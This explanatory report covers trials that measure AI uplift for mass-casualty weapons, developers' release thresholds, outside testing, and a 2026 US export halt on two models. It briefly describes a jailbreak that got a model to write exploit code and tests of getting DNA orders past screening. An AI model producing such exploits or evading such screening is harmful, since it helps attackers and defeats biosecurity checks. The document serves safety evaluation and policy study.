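Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

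The researchers had decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The model group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

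Counting only completed tasks misses people who got most of the way, so the researchers also broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. A larger share of the model group reached each step, except for the final step of one task.

Hong and colleagues then built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimates that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect, though the model puts the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after learning that the main measure had shown no effect, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

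### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

The main result of the laboratory trial depends on a small difference, with four people finishing in the model group and five in the comparison group. If two more people in the model group had finished, it would have been ahead.

The researchers had planned for many more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and chose a trial size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Outside experts and forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high.

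With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 in the model group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant on the test the researchers used. Even if the models helped enough to produce 13 successes on average, luck could easily have produced fewer. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, then for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain, the models would have had to more than triple a novice's chance of success, to about 22%, or 17 of the 77 people in the model group.

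Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So even if the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do this work, the trial would probably still have reported "no significant difference".

The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. On the main measure, the model group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's. (The combined estimate's interval also happens to end at 2.62.) If the chatbots of mid-2025 had made novices ten times as likely to succeed, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed.

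Standard statistical tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms. OpenAI points out that in safety testing, a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. If a regulator treated "not significant" as a pass, developers would also have an incentive to run small trials, because a trial with ten people would almost never find a significant effect.

A better rule might require a developer to show that uplift is below some agreed limit. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so the trial would pass if the limit were three times the internet group's success rate, but not if it were twice that rate. This rule would give developers a reason to run larger trials, which have narrower intervals, but somebody would still have to choose the limit.

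After a pilot with ten people, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that trials should drop significance tests and instead describe in detail how a model changes what people do. One of their reasons is that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This seems reasonable for research, and a detailed description might well explain why people fail, but a law that made release depend on uplift would need a yes-or-no answer.

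### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, which attempts to set the rules of a trial before it begins by requiring researchers to specify three things.

The first is who takes part. For biology and chemistry, participants must have passed at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field. The framework leaves out complete beginners, who probably couldn't use the model's advice, and trained people, who might not need it. The second is the scope of the attack, including which stages a plan must cover, from getting materials to avoiding detection. The third is what counts as an improvement. Experts score each stage of a plan without knowing whether its writer had access to the model, and also estimate the chance that the whole plan would work.

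Participants join one of three groups. The first writes a plan without the model, the second writes one with the model, and the third writes one without the model, then returns on a second day to revise it with the model's help. Researchers can then measure separately how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve one.

The framework counts uplift as material if at least one of the experts' scores improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and must also be at least 10% of the scale, such as one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For an overall finding of uplift, three further conditions must hold:

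- Experts rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction.
- More than 70% of those plans draw on conversations in which the model gave practical scientific instructions, which researchers identify by searching for keywords.
- The experts' estimates of the plans' chances of success exceed a minimum based on how often real plots have succeeded.

The researchers tried the framework on an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants and 67 experts. The table shows the results, with the minimum for each estimate in brackets. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, so its figure is the chance of delivering that material, and it has no casualty estimate.

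| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | not estimated |

Only the radiological results met every condition. The developer then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

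Under the framework, researchers can't choose a flattering measure after seeing the results, and a gain too small to matter doesn't count even if it is statistically significant. Testing the four types of weapon separately was also useful, because a trial limited to biology, like most earlier ones, would have missed the one area where this model made a material difference.

But the rule could easily miss uplift. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch, but didn't help them revise existing ones, would not count as giving material uplift. This could well happen, because the study found that the two kinds of help moved in opposite directions for at least one type of weapon. Dividing the sample among four types of weapon and three groups also leaves only about 45 people per group, so a finding of "no material uplift" in biology doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

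The comparison for revised plans has the opposite weakness. People who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them, and nobody in the control group got a second day without the model. The extra time may therefore account for part of any improvement.

The further conditions vary in usefulness. Between 96% and 98% of plans passed the keyword test in every area, so it hardly distinguishes one result from another. The minimums for success are based on few cases. No biological plot in the database used to set them caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the biological minimum on the four plots, out of 89, that caused at least ten. None of the 42 radiological plots caused 100 casualties either, yet the experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 21% chance of causing mass casualties. Either students with a chatbot write much better plans than real plotters did, or the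 experts' estimates are much too high. The second explanation seems more likely to me, but nobody can test it.

The framework excludes trained biologists as participants because most developers' safety policies concern what a model would newly enable novices to do. A model could therefore pass while giving substantial help to someone with training. In OpenAI's trial, biologists with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though the biologists also had the less restricted version.

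### Why written plans and laboratory work can give different answers

Trials that grade written answers can overstate how much a model would help someone do laboratory work, because models are good at producing text. OpenAI found that people with access to GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but suggested that people without it might have found the same details and not written them down.

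Laboratory work also exposes mistakes that a reader might miss. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed these errors in a written plan, but a novice would have little chance of spotting them.

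Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who could use models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people who couldn't became more convinced that models would have helped.

Laboratory trials may not always give the truer answer. The volunteers may not have got the most out of the models, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The trial also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work, so even the few people who completed the core tasks did not show they could do the whole job unaided.

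Written trials can understate uplift too. Participants in the threshold study had six hours to write their first plan, while a real attacker might have months to question a model and correct mistakes. Nobody will carry out the plans, so the experts' scores remain predictions. An attacker would need to plan an attack and also carry it out. Written trials are better suited to measuring a model's help with planning, and laboratory trials to measuring its help with carrying out the plan.

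### Cost and delay

The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of paid volunteer time, since 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. A trial able to detect smaller effects would need many more people. A standard formula gives the approximate number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain:

*n* ≈ 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without the model, *p*₂ is the rate with it, and 6.2 reflects the 80% chance and the 5% limit on false alarms. If a model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would need about 250 people in each group. If it raised the rate to 9.2%, or 1.4 times the original, each group would need about 1,300. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people, because more of them would succeed, but the tasks would be less like the work an attacker would have to do.

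Security adds to the expense. OpenAI ran criminal background checks on its participants, took away the biologists' phones, and watched them in person at a secure site. It also kept the trial small to limit how many people learned about biological threats, though larger trials would give clearer results.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the researchers gave the model group access to both, to one of them only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. They caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

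Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* describes ways to make the trials easier to run and compare. For example, researchers could share libraries of standard tasks and keep versioned records of the test systems they use. This would save each team from designing a trial from scratch, although volunteers would still need weeks to do the laboratory work.

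## How developers turn test results into release decisions

Several of the largest developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they decide what level of capability is too dangerous and what to do when tests show that a model has reached it. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can amend it.

The frameworks follow much the same steps. A developer defines a threshold, a level of capability that calls for extra protection, and tests the model against it. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to release the model.

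Reaching a threshold doesn't usually stop a release. The developer can offer the model as a hosted service with filters, or give the full version only to approved users. These measures don't work for an open-weight model, so its developer has to argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to need them. Meta made this argument for its Code World Model, which it rated a "moderate" risk because similar open models were already available. If every developer reasons this way, risk could grow, because each new model could be slightly more capable than the last without anyone deciding that the total increase was acceptable.

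### Where developers set their thresholds

The table compares thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and Meta's come from the summary of its 2025 framework in the Code World Model report. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind also paraphrase 2025 frameworks, and later versions may differ. The last two rows draw on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI.

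| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: substitutes for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more |
| OpenAI | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human |
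| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | CB1: spreads medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill | CB2: spreads high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people |
| xAI | Has thresholds, but no procedure connects them to release decisions | |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | |

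The lower thresholds mostly concern people with limited skill and weapons that already exist, while the higher ones concern skilled people and worse weapons. Similar labels don't always mean the same thing. Anthropic's CB-2 covers only novel weapons, while Meta's CB2 covers a high-impact biological weapon even if it isn't novel, so a model could reach Meta's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. Only Google DeepMind's threshold covers radiological and nuclear weapons, although radiological weapons were the one area where the trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights found material uplift.

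Anthropic explains that the team using the model in CB-2 might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares the model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so the threshold doesn't move when competitors release better ones. Meta compares its models with what is available now, so its standard loosens as other open models improve.

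Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't define these thresholds by a test score or a size of effect. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want measurable thresholds. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance but stopped in 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict. This position is reasonable because tests quickly become too easy, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company applies its thresholds consistently.

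### The decision on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic made a close decision in June 2026 and explained it in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. The *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra filters on biology, chemistry and computer security. Anthropic lifts the relevant filters in Claude Mythos 5, which it gives only to a small number of vetted partners.

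The decision on CB-1 was fairly easy, even though the automated results were mixed. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test with images, compared with 22.1% for experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. In a test of getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks, it produced workable designs for only 2 of 10 targets, and even "low concern" required all 10. But experts who probed the model for harmful help were impressed, and Anthropic says it would have needed compelling evidence not to treat the model as CB-1.

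The strongest sign that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from an exercise in defending a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a plan. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

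This suggests that the model can substitute for specialist knowledge, which is what CB-2 is about. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. And with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance alone.

Mythos 5 also did better than earlier models at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble, even when the data it learned from was potentially misleading. Several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet and found significant uplift, though the trial was too small to measure it precisely.

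The results of an attack-planning trial were less clear. Five teams of three people reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 mainly because it rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and because it showed poor judgement, for example by carrying out plans in which it had already noticed flaws. The company also discounted impressive results from short exercises because, in its experience, models do less well on real work, and getting the best out of them takes expertise in both science and AI.

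These are good reasons to doubt that a novice could use Mythos 5 to develop a new weapon. They are less convincing for CB-2, which concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs, because such a team could supply much of the judgement and expertise that the model lacks. Nobody could check whether the model's biological designs would work, and that uncertainty doesn't favour either answer.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but couldn't replace most of the world-class experts they would need. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", and did not define "low" numerically.

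Anthropic made this judgement itself. Its specialists wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, made the final decision. Outside testers contributed evidence, but the company didn't need their agreement.

### A threshold that changed two weeks earlier

The answer also depended on the wording of CB-2, which Anthropic had just changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and if the weapons involved could do far more damage than Covid-19. On 26 May, two weeks before the system card appeared, Anthropic revised the threshold so that a model also had to be able to substitute for scarce experts, but the harm only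 had to be comparable with that of Covid-19. Anthropic (2026) said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

The change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model seems to meet the old condition on help, but it may not meet the old condition on harm. Anthropic was presumably already testing the model when it changed the standard, though this doesn't prove that it wanted a particular answer. No outside body had to approve the change.

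A finding that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 might not have changed the release much. Anthropic's policy would have required it to extend its existing protections to more biological uses and share advice on the most worrying threats with policymakers. Anthropic had already added filters on advanced biological research to Fable 5.

The finding would mainly have drawn attention to Anthropic's security. The company recommends that any developer with a CB-2 model protect it well enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing it. It accepts that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't, so the finding wouldn't have obliged it to hold the model back.

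In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion, "with some uncertainty", about an updated model, Mythos 5.1. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before.

### Precautionary designations

A developer can also treat a model as having reached a threshold without deciding whether it has. OpenAI first did this for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated it as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

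With this approach, a developer doesn't have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it with weaker protection while waiting for the result of a laboratory trial. Outsiders learn less from the designation, though, because it could apply to a model just below the threshold or one far above it. Biologists with legitimate questions also lose some of the model's help, perhaps unnecessarily.

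Developers can more easily be cautious when caution means applying filters they have already built. This may help explain why Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but wanted stronger evidence for CB-2, where adequate protection would be much harder. If the law banned every model that reached a threshold, developers would have a strong reason to stop assuming, as a precaution, that their models had reached it.

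### How trusted access works

Trusted-access programmes are meant to reduce the disruption that filters cause legitimate users. When the filters on Fable 5 pass a request to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, users of Anthropic's app see a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted to use the older model as a fallback. Anthropic says it made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and plans to make them more precise.

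For researchers who need more than this, Anthropic is introducing a programme that gives vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Plans it published in 2024 set two criteria for relaxing safeguards: the user's general trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended work. Both are broad, and Anthropic decides who meets them.

Vetting should stop most people who have no good reason to ask about dangerous biology, but an insider would probably pass it.

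### What the frameworks leave to the developer

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

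Some of these changes made the company more accountable. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Unless they do, it has to commission a review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, so a model's ability to help make weapons doesn't trigger one.

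In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Nobody would have known about these lapses if the company hadn't reported them. It then extended the interval to six months, sensibly arguing that rushed tests are worse. But a company that missed a legal deadline couldn't respond by extending it.

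Other developers are even less clear about who can stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is uncertain which body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

### The pledge to pause

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm, whatever its competitors did, until it had safeguards that kept the risk below an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, which made its commitment less firm.

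Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also argues that third parties should ultimately judge whether each developer has made a good enough case that its models are safe.

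The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until it can match those protections.

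However, "highly capable" here means able to automate AI research. A model that could help develop biological weapons but couldn't automate AI research wouldn't trigger either commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

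Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, partly on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks. In that case, the company must publish its reasoning, and if the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the trustees must approve the decision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong a description of Anthropic's policy, which still promises specific protections against CB-1 misuse.

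Anthropic's argument is most convincing for a company whose competitors have equally capable models, because attackers could get much the same help elsewhere. It is less convincing for a company in the lead. Experts who tested Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had evaluated, so delaying its release might have kept an advantage from attackers for a time. The commitment that covers a company in the lead applies only to models that can automate AI research.

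### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute graded each company overall and in six areas. The two areas most closely related to release decisions are the company's safety framework and how well it assesses risk.

| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
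| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The experts chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and some campaign for regulation, so another panel might well have been more generous. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their exact grades. The framework grades also reflect more than the frameworks, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published none but still received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

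The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic published the Mythos 5 system card. Even with later evidence, a good grade for a framework wouldn't show that a company had followed it. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right officer made the CB-2 decision without considering whether the decision was correct.

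## Outside testing and government access before release

Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, but several let outsiders test it first. In the United States and Britain, these outsiders include government bodies, which have no product to sell and may know things about weapons threats that a company doesn't. These bodies could only advise until June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days.

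### What outside testers do

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models for risks in computer security, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Neither Meta nor Reflection AI is among these five companies, although testing before release matters most for open-weight models.

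Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. This could be useful when testing for weapons information, because evaluators in those settings could use threat information that a company isn't allowed to see. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that developers had not yet released.

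If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, but it cannot hold the model back, and the developer decides what to do. CAISI describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for compulsory testing, partly because a developer can leave the current arrangement at any time. It also argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic testing.

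The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on developers' consent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the company released the model in June 2026. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method of getting round the safeguards that works on a wide range of dangerous requests.

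AISI's access also depends on American policy. The Trump administration asked US developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It had reversed that decision by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Private evaluators usually work under contract to the developer. They can offer specialist skills, as the biologists who probed Mythos 5 did. But the developer chooses them, decides what they can see, and often has a say in what they publish.

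All these testers have little time. Few developers would delay a launch for the weeks that a laboratory trial takes. Testing just before a release therefore consists mostly of exams, computer-based tasks and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of the model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending computer systems, but in section 3 Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a way for the government to see new models early.

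The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above it. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
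- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks before its public release, the public would get it 44 days after the government did. Earlier drafts would have allowed the government 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

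The benchmark determines only whether the order covers a model, so a model can't fail it in the ordinary sense. The order doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a dangerous ability during the 30 days.

Section 3 also expressly bars anyone from reading it as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This bar limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on the bar to challenge a restriction imposed under another law.

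The order doesn't mention biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would not cover a model that could give excellent help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The strongest general models tend to be good at both, as Mythos 5 is, so the gap matters most for specialised biological tools and for models whose hacking ability has been limited by their developers. The order doesn't stop officials from also testing a covered model's biological capabilities, but it doesn't require them to.

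For other models, biological testing before release still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements. Section 3 gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations, rather than the intelligence and cyber-defence agencies.

### The halt of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. The requirement also applied to the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

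Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

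Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department does this by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without issuing a general rule for the industry.

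Applying these powers to a hosted AI model was new in at least three ways. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access was before Congress, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked them. The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

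Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says he gave no specific details and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from anyone. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its products back on sale.

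On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations he had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria he would use to lift the restriction. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

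The halt ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until he withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick attributing the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

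Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it is hard to see why one narrow jailbreak justified a worldwide halt.

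For future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. It did not promise to delay a release if the testers object.

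US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this early access did not prevent the dispute. The government acted three days after the release because of another company's finding.

The halt concerned hacking, but neither legal provision is limited to hacking, so officials could try the same method on a model that helped people make biological weapons. The method would work poorly there because export controls restrict foreigners. A developer that could verify nationality would be free to keep serving an American who wanted to make a weapon.

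### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests concern hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

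The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. According to Conner, outsiders didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, as it does for developers' own private tests. It is harder to justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and how a developer can contest the result. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework by September, while the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

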